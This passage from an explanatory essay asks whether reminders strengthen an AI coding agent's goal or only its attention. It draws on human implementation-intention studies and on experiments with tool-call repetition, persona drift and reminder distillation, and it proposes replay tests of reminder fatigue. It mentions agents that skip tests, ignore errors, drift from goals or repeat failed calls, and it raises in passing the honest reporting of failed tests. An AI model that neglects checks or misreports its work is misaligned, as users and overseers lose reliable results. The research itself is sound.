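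Models allow a cleaner test because researchers can save a conversation and replay it from the same point with different earlier messages. They could record a coding agent's session, stop it just after an edit that needs testing, and make four versions with the same agent actions and tool results but different inserted messages. Each neutral message, such as a note that the session log is up to date, would have the same number of tokens as the reminder it replaced.

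| Nine earlier messages | Latest message | What the version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | How often the agent runs the tests unprompted |
| Neutral | Reminder | The response to a first reminder |
| Reminders | Neutral | Any lasting effect of the earlier reminders |
| Reminders | Reminder | The response to a tenth reminder |

Fatigue would mean that the agent ran the tests less often in the fourth version than in the second. Context length, need and the difficulty of the bug are the same in both, so they could not explain the difference. The first and third versions help distinguish fatigue from a reduced need for reminders. If earlier reminders have already made the agent test more often by itself, the tenth reminder will add less than the first did only because the agent needs it less.

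About 200 saved conversations would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, though fewer would probably be enough because each conversation appears in all four versions. They should include some conversations where the agent obeyed the earlier reminders and others where it ignored them. Models tend to continue their earlier behaviour, so fatigue might appear only after a run of ignored reminders, much as clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once usually dismissed it again.

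Another version could word each of the nine earlier reminders differently. If the agent then responded to the tenth as well as to a first reminder, the earlier weaker response would be due to repeating the same text, as it seems to have been for the students who always saw the same warning design. A separate version could send the nine earlier reminders when no test was due. If the agent responded less to the tenth after these than after nine useful reminders, that would suggest it had treated the reminders as unreliable.

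The researchers should also stop some sessions when the agent has just run the tests and changed nothing since, so that the right response to a reminder is to do nothing. A fatigued agent would run fewer needless tests after the tenth reminder than after the first, while an agent that took each reminder as further evidence that a test was due would run more.

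## Whether a reminder changes the goal or only attention

An agent that runs its tests after a reminder may have become more committed to producing working code, or it may just be responding to the latest mention of tests in its context. Running the tests is consistent with either explanation, but only a stronger goal should outlast the reminder and improve other behaviour that serves the same end.

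### The argument for attention alone

The argument starts from the fact that ordinary use does not change a model's parameters, so a reminder can affect an agent only through the text in its context. It also depends on the assumption that a reminder adds no information, because the instruction is already in the context. If so, the reminder can only give that instruction more influence over the next output, by offsetting the dilution caused by a long context.

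The assumption about information is often false. "You changed the parser and have not run the tests" adds the information that a test is due now, which was not in the original rule. Some reminders do only repeat a rule, though, and for these the argument has some experimental support. Xiang got models to follow "answer only in French" more often by raising their attention to it, without adding a word. Without the boost, 78% of eight-turn conversations with a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed in French throughout. With it, up to 91% did, a difference of only four conversations out of 32. The boost had a much larger effect on long single answers from a smaller model.

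Extra attention can therefore be enough to improve compliance. A reminder may still change the goal, because the text that sets the goal also takes effect through attention. If a model has anything like a goal, it is presumably a pattern in its internal state that influences many decisions, and a reminder could strengthen that pattern through attention. Whether a reminder changes the goal or only attention should affect how far the benefit spreads and how long it lasts.

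Another possibility, from psychology, is that a reminder links a cue to an action, as an if-then plan does, without affecting the goal. The table shows what each account predicts when a coding agent receives the reminder "Run the tests after every edit".

| Test | More attention to the text | A stronger goal | A link from cue to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the reminder | The benefit ends, apart from any effect of what the agent wrote in the meantime | The benefit lasts | The benefit lasts |
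| Measure a rule it did not mention, such as updating the documentation | No change, or a small loss | Improvement | No change, or a small loss |
| Reword it without changing its meaning | The benefit depends on how well the new words match the rule and the situation | The same benefit | The same benefit if the cue and action are still clear |
| Change the situation, so that a script edits the file | A benefit only if the new text still matches the reminder | A benefit wherever the goal applies | A benefit in similar situations, including some where the action is wrong |

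The removal test works differently in a model than in a person. After software deletes a reminder and the model rereads the remaining text, the model's input is the same as if it had taken the same actions without the reminder. Any lasting benefit must come from that remaining text, such as a record of ten test runs that the model keeps imitating.

### How people's plans do on the same tests

People pass the removal test. In the experiment by Papies and colleagues, students who had planned an unusual route still took it more often a week later.

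If-then plans do not seem to work by strengthening the goal. *Consider it done!* (2011) reports that unfinished goals caused intrusive thoughts while people read and made them worse at solving anagrams. Letting people make specific plans for those goals removed both effects. The plan apparently let them stop thinking about the goal, whereas a reminder is supposed to bring it back to mind.

A plan can also make people overlook other ways of reaching the same goal. Scientific American describes an experiment in which the psychologist Masicampo asked volunteers to look up the actor Bill Murray's birth date after finishing some online tasks. Some planned to use the film website IMDb, which made them much more likely to remember. But when the session ended early with Wikipedia on the screen, about two-thirds of these planners missed the chance to look it up there. Volunteers without a specific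 plan could adapt. If planning had strengthened the goal, the planners should have done at least as well on Wikipedia.

Plans carry over to situations that resemble the planned one. *Conditional or unconditional?* (Brewster, Elliott and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 139 drivers who sped more often than they intended to. Three groups made plans to avoid speeding in particular situations, choosing responses such as driving in a lower gear. A control group read road-safety messages. Everyone then drove in a simulator, where a car tailgated them, a slow vehicle held them up and then pulled over, and a line of cars overtook them.

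| Situations named in the plans | Difference in speeding from the control group (d) |
|---|---|
| The same as those in the simulator | −0.72 |
| Similar | −0.95 |
| Different | −0.23, not statistically significant |

A similar situation might be leaving stationary traffic instead of getting free of a slow vehicle, while a different one might be meeting a red light. Two of the researchers chose the situations by judgement, so the study does not show how similar a new situation has to be for a plan to transfer. It also does not show that plans for different situations are useless, because with 40 people in that group and 33 in the control group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to +0.2. Participants drove straight after planning, so we do not know whether the transfer lasts.

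Transfer becomes a problem when a similar situation calls for a different action. In *More than planned*, Bieleke, Legrand and colleagues (2018) had people sort shapes by pressing one of two keys. Some aimed to sort a particular shape as fast as possible, while others planned to press the correct key as soon as they saw that shape. In the third experiment, which analysed data from 80 women, the planners were faster on the planned shape and on similar shapes that needed the same key. They made more errors when a similar shape needed the other key and when a dissimilar shape needed the planned key.

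Planners and non-planners were equally committed to responding quickly, so a difference in commitment does not explain these results. They are consistent with the idea that planning links one kind of cue to one action, which may weaken the links to alternatives. The evidence comes mainly from this experiment. The first experiment showed only weak trends in the same direction, and the second, a smaller and easier version, was inconclusive.

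Wording matters for people too, since if-then plans have larger average effects than schedules, but the word-pair reminders worked without an if-then sentence. Removing the reminder cannot show whether it created a link between a cue and a response or strengthened the goal, because either would produce a lasting benefit. Planners did no better than non-planners on the dissimilar shapes that needed the other key, which are the closest match to a rule the reminder doesn't mention. Human plans also behave more like links than like stronger goals when the situation changes. An unchanged goal would therefore not distinguish a model's reminder from an implementation intention. The more important difference is that the human link remains after the words are removed.

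### What instructions change inside a model

Some instructions affect much more of a model's processing than others. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 17 models the same 100 questions with and without each of 20 system prompts, and compared the models' internal activity layer by layer. They counted a layer as changed if its similarity score fell below 0.95, where 1 means the activity has the same structure in both cases. The table gives averages for the 14 smaller models.

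| Type of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50% |
| Output format | 45% |
| Subject area | 26% |
| Safety rules | 7% |
| Minimal instruction | 5% |

To check whether the changed layers mattered, Usama and Chang replaced the activity in those layers with activity recorded without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the output more than doing the same to the least-changed layers. They measured only the share of lines that looked like code in answers to ten programming questions.

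A persona prompt therefore changes how the model processes a wide range of questions, beyond giving it one sentence to consult. This is closer to what the goal account needs. Safety prompts have much less effect, although a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from any layer's activity. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety rules without deeply acting on them.

Another explanation is that the rules rarely applied to the questions, which covered general knowledge, reasoning and writing. A rule about refusing harmful requests, for example, should not change the answer to a harmless one. A pending intention should likewise have little effect before its cue appears. The decisive comparison would use questions that trigger the rule.

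These experiments compare having an instruction with not having one, so they do not show what a reminder adds to an instruction already in the context. Researchers could use the same method to test that by repeating one rule late in a conversation and checking whether the change extends to decisions governed by other rules. If it does, behaviour should change as well. For example, reminding an agent to report failed tests honestly might also make it more careful to stay within its permissions.

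Some earlier results suggest the opposite. In Serval's ledger experiment, a list of codes helped the model recognise duplicates but made it lose count. The models that Mittal tested solved arithmetic problems less accurately when they also had to follow a formatting rule. Neither experiment included a reminder of a value, and a value may affect other decisions in a way a list of codes could not.

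There is some weak evidence on how a reminder's wording affects the model. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares repeating a full persona description with a shorter reminder that asks the model to reflect on the persona in its system prompt. Repeating the description worked slightly better overall, but the difference was not significant in either subgroup. The attention account predicts this result because the full description puts the relevant words nearby. But the full description also leaves the model less to work out, which could also explain the result, and the study did not measure attention.

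### Telling an agent not to repeat a failed call

An instruction can have little effect when the text around it encourages the opposite behaviour. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied small agents that repeat a faulty tool call after receiving an error message. Agent software normally keeps the call and the error in the context so that the model can learn from the mistake. Gumaan measured whether keeping them makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

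The measure is the change in the natural logarithm of the call's probability, which is expressed in nats:

Δ = ln(p_after) − ln(p_before).

Each nat added to a call's log-probability multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. In six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, recording the failed call raised its log-probability by an average of 17.4 nats. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three other possible calls, including the correct one, and found that its share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 6% to 54%.

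To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that said nothing about success or failure. The call's log-probability still rose by 14.5 nats. About 83% of the effect therefore came from the call being in the context, and the error message added a little more. In a second set of tests, the models repaired short programs. There, the error messages slightly reduced repetition, but the copying effect was far larger.

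Gumaan then compared several remedies with the ordinary transcript. An explicit instruction not to repeat a failed call changed the log-probability of repeating it by +0.07 nats (95% interval −0.07 to +0.21). This makes the call about 7% more likely, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong changed the log-probability by −13.22 nats, making the call about 550,000 times less likely. The factor is so large because the effect multiplies across the call's roughly 17 tokens, each of which becomes only about 2.2 times less likely on average.

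The average for the instruction covers two models and the average for the description covers all six, but on those same two models the description had an even larger effect, at −16.37 nats. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from removing the words of the call rather than from explaining the mistake.

The instruction barely reduced these models' copying of the recorded call. This shows that it had too little influence to overcome their tendency to copy, but not that they failed to understand it. The instruction also named no alternative action, so a fairer comparison with if-then plans would use a rule such as "if a call fails, correct the argument named in the error before trying again".

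Gumaan also let one model, with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks.

| What the software did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Kept both, but blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% |
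| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the attempt made repetition much worse. The model always chose its most probable next token, so when the software restored the earlier context, the model produced the same call again.

The instruction did not measurably reduce repetition, but the number of tasks solved rose from 10 to 14. If this is a real effect, the instruction improved something it did not mention, as the goal account predicts. It may have made the model more careful in general. But the gain is only four tasks, and an exact test would give p = 0.125 even if every task solved without the instruction was also solved with it.

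The copying effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be a poor guide to current frontier models. But Qwen3-235B also continued the behaviour of an agent that had drifted from its goal, so copying is not limited to very small models.

### A reminder that made no measurable difference

In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested whether a reminder helps an agent finish its work, using Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on 98 coding tasks. The agent had a helper that searched the code and reported what it found. When the conversation grew too long, the software shortened it, which could remove these findings. In one condition, the software put the helper's latest finding back into the agent's instructions, along with any notes the agent had written.

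The agent solved 47 tasks with this reminder and 48 without it. The reminder appeared to help on the first 48 tasks, where the agent solved 29 with it and 25 without it. Renor then added 50 more tasks, and the agent solved 18 of those with the reminder and 23 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Chance is a likely explanation for the reversal. When Renor ran the first 48 tasks twice under the same conditions, without the reminder, nine of them (19%) changed between solved and unsolved. Across the whole experiment, only 13 of the 98 tasks (13%) had different outcomes with and without the reminder.

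This variation determines how small an effect the experiment could detect. If a share c of tasks changes outcome between runs, the smallest difference that n paired tasks have an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(c / n).

With c at 0.19 and n at 98, the smallest detectable difference is 12 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take almost 600 tasks. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 6.3, so the results are evidence against a large benefit, but a modest one is still possible.

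The agent also did not always get the reminder. In the first 48 tasks, the software had something to restore after only 71 of 122 cuts, partly because the helper had not always been used by then. The agent wrote notes in only six of the 48 runs. The memory system added about 2,000 tokens to every request, which left less room for the work.

Renor's reminder restored a fact the agent had found, not a goal or an instruction, so the null result is weak evidence about whether reminders affect goals. The result is more useful as a warning about small comparisons of single runs, including Gumaan's 24 tasks.

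### Training with reminders, then working without them

For a reminder's benefit to last without the reminder in the context, training has to change the model's parameters. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this called On-Policy Reminder Distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Here the two start as identical copies, but only the teacher sees reminders.

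Before the split, the model trains first on 8,000 successful coding sessions and then on 2,000 examples of following reminders. The second round matters because the original model followed only 46% of the reminders it received, and coding training raised this to just 49%. Training on reminders raised it to 77%.

The student then attempts coding tasks without reminders, and software tests the result. If the attempt succeeds, training makes the student more likely to repeat it. If it fails, the system reviews the attempt and writes two kinds of reminder. One summarises the failed tests and stays visible to the teacher throughout. Each of the others responds to a particular moment, such as an error message the student ignored, and is visible to the teacher only for the next decision.

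The teacher does not redo the task. It reads the student's failed attempt with the reminders added and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities, calculated without the reminders, towards the teacher's. The quantity it reduces is

D = Σ s(y) ln[s(y) / t(y)],

where s(y) is the student's probability for token y and t(y) is the teacher's. This has the same form as the divergence that Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift.

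Suppose the student has just edited the parser and has a 20% chance of running the tests and an 80% chance of declaring the work finished. For the teacher, whose context includes a reminder that the edit is untested, the chances are 90% and 10%. If each action is a single token, D is 1.36 nats. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, D falls to 0.04 nats. The student now usually runs the tests at this point, although the reminder was never in its context.

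Four times during training, the system replaces the teacher with a copy of the improved student. When training ends, it discards the teacher and the reminders. Luo and colleagues tested each stage on three benchmarks of real software problems, using versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. In 200 other tasks, they also counted mistakes such as ignoring an error or failing to check an edit. No model in the table received reminders during these tests.

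| Training | Tasks solved, 4B model | Tasks solved, 9B model | Error events, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36.6% | 44.4% | 446 |
| Coding | 39.3% | 47.9% | 378 |
| Coding and reminder-following | 41.6% | 50.5% | – |
| Coding and distillation | 44.3% | 53.3% | – |
| All three | 47.9% | 55.9% | 222 |

Ordinary coding training accounts for 68 of the 224 errors that disappeared, or about 30%. The other 156 disappeared during the two later stages, but we cannot tell how many each stage removed because there is no error count between them. We can separate all three stages in the task results, where coding training contributed 2.7 of the 4B model's total gain of 11.3 percentage points, reminder-following 2.3 and distillation 6.3.

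Even those 6.3 points may not all come from reminders, because the distillation stage also trains the student on its own successes. In their ablations, Luo and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, but they never removed the teacher's reminders. The 4B model solved 46.3% of tasks, only 1.6 points below the best result, when learning from successes had four times the weight of learning from reminders, and 46.0% with the weights reversed.

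There is no comparison with a student that learns only from its successes. At the start, a teacher without reminders would make the same predictions as the student, so the student could learn nothing from it. Any additional benefit from the failed attempts would therefore have to begin with the reminders.

### More like a habit than a plan

The student model trained by distillation keeps its behavior after the reminder is removed because training changed its parameters, which a reminder in a prompt can't do. In this respect it is more like a person, who can act on an intention long after the words are gone. But people can acquire a lasting response by making a plan or by forming a habit, and distillation seems closer to forming a habit.

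A person can make an if-then plan in a few seconds. Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues describe such plans as conscious thought that leads to automatic action later. The student never reads the reminder or adopts a rule, and its behaviour changes gradually over thousands of attempts. People likewise form habits through repetition, often without deciding to.

The comparison is imperfect. A person usually forms a habit by repeating an action, whereas the student learns from attempts in which it did the wrong thing. Human plans also have some of the properties of habits, which is why Gollwitzer calls them "instant habits". For example, Bieleke and colleagues point out that someone who plans a route to work may take it by mistake at the weekend.

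Researchers could check for that kind of mistake by telling the trained student not to run the tests after a particular edit, perhaps because they take hours, and seeing whether it runs them anyway. If it did so more often than a model that had learned only from its own successes, reminder training would have produced something like a habit that overrides the current instruction. If it obeyed, its trained behavior would be more flexible than a habit.

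The errors that Luo and colleagues counted fall into the same four categories as the moment-specific reminders, so a separate test is needed to show whether reminders about one kind of mistake also reduce another. One category covers checking work after an edit, and another covers finding the right part of the code to change. Researchers could leave all reminders about checking out of the training, then count how often the student fails to check its edits. If it failed less often than a student trained only on its successes, the other reminders would have improved checking too, as we would expect if they had strengthened the goal. If the failures fell only when the training included reminders about checking, the student would have learned particular responses to particular situations.
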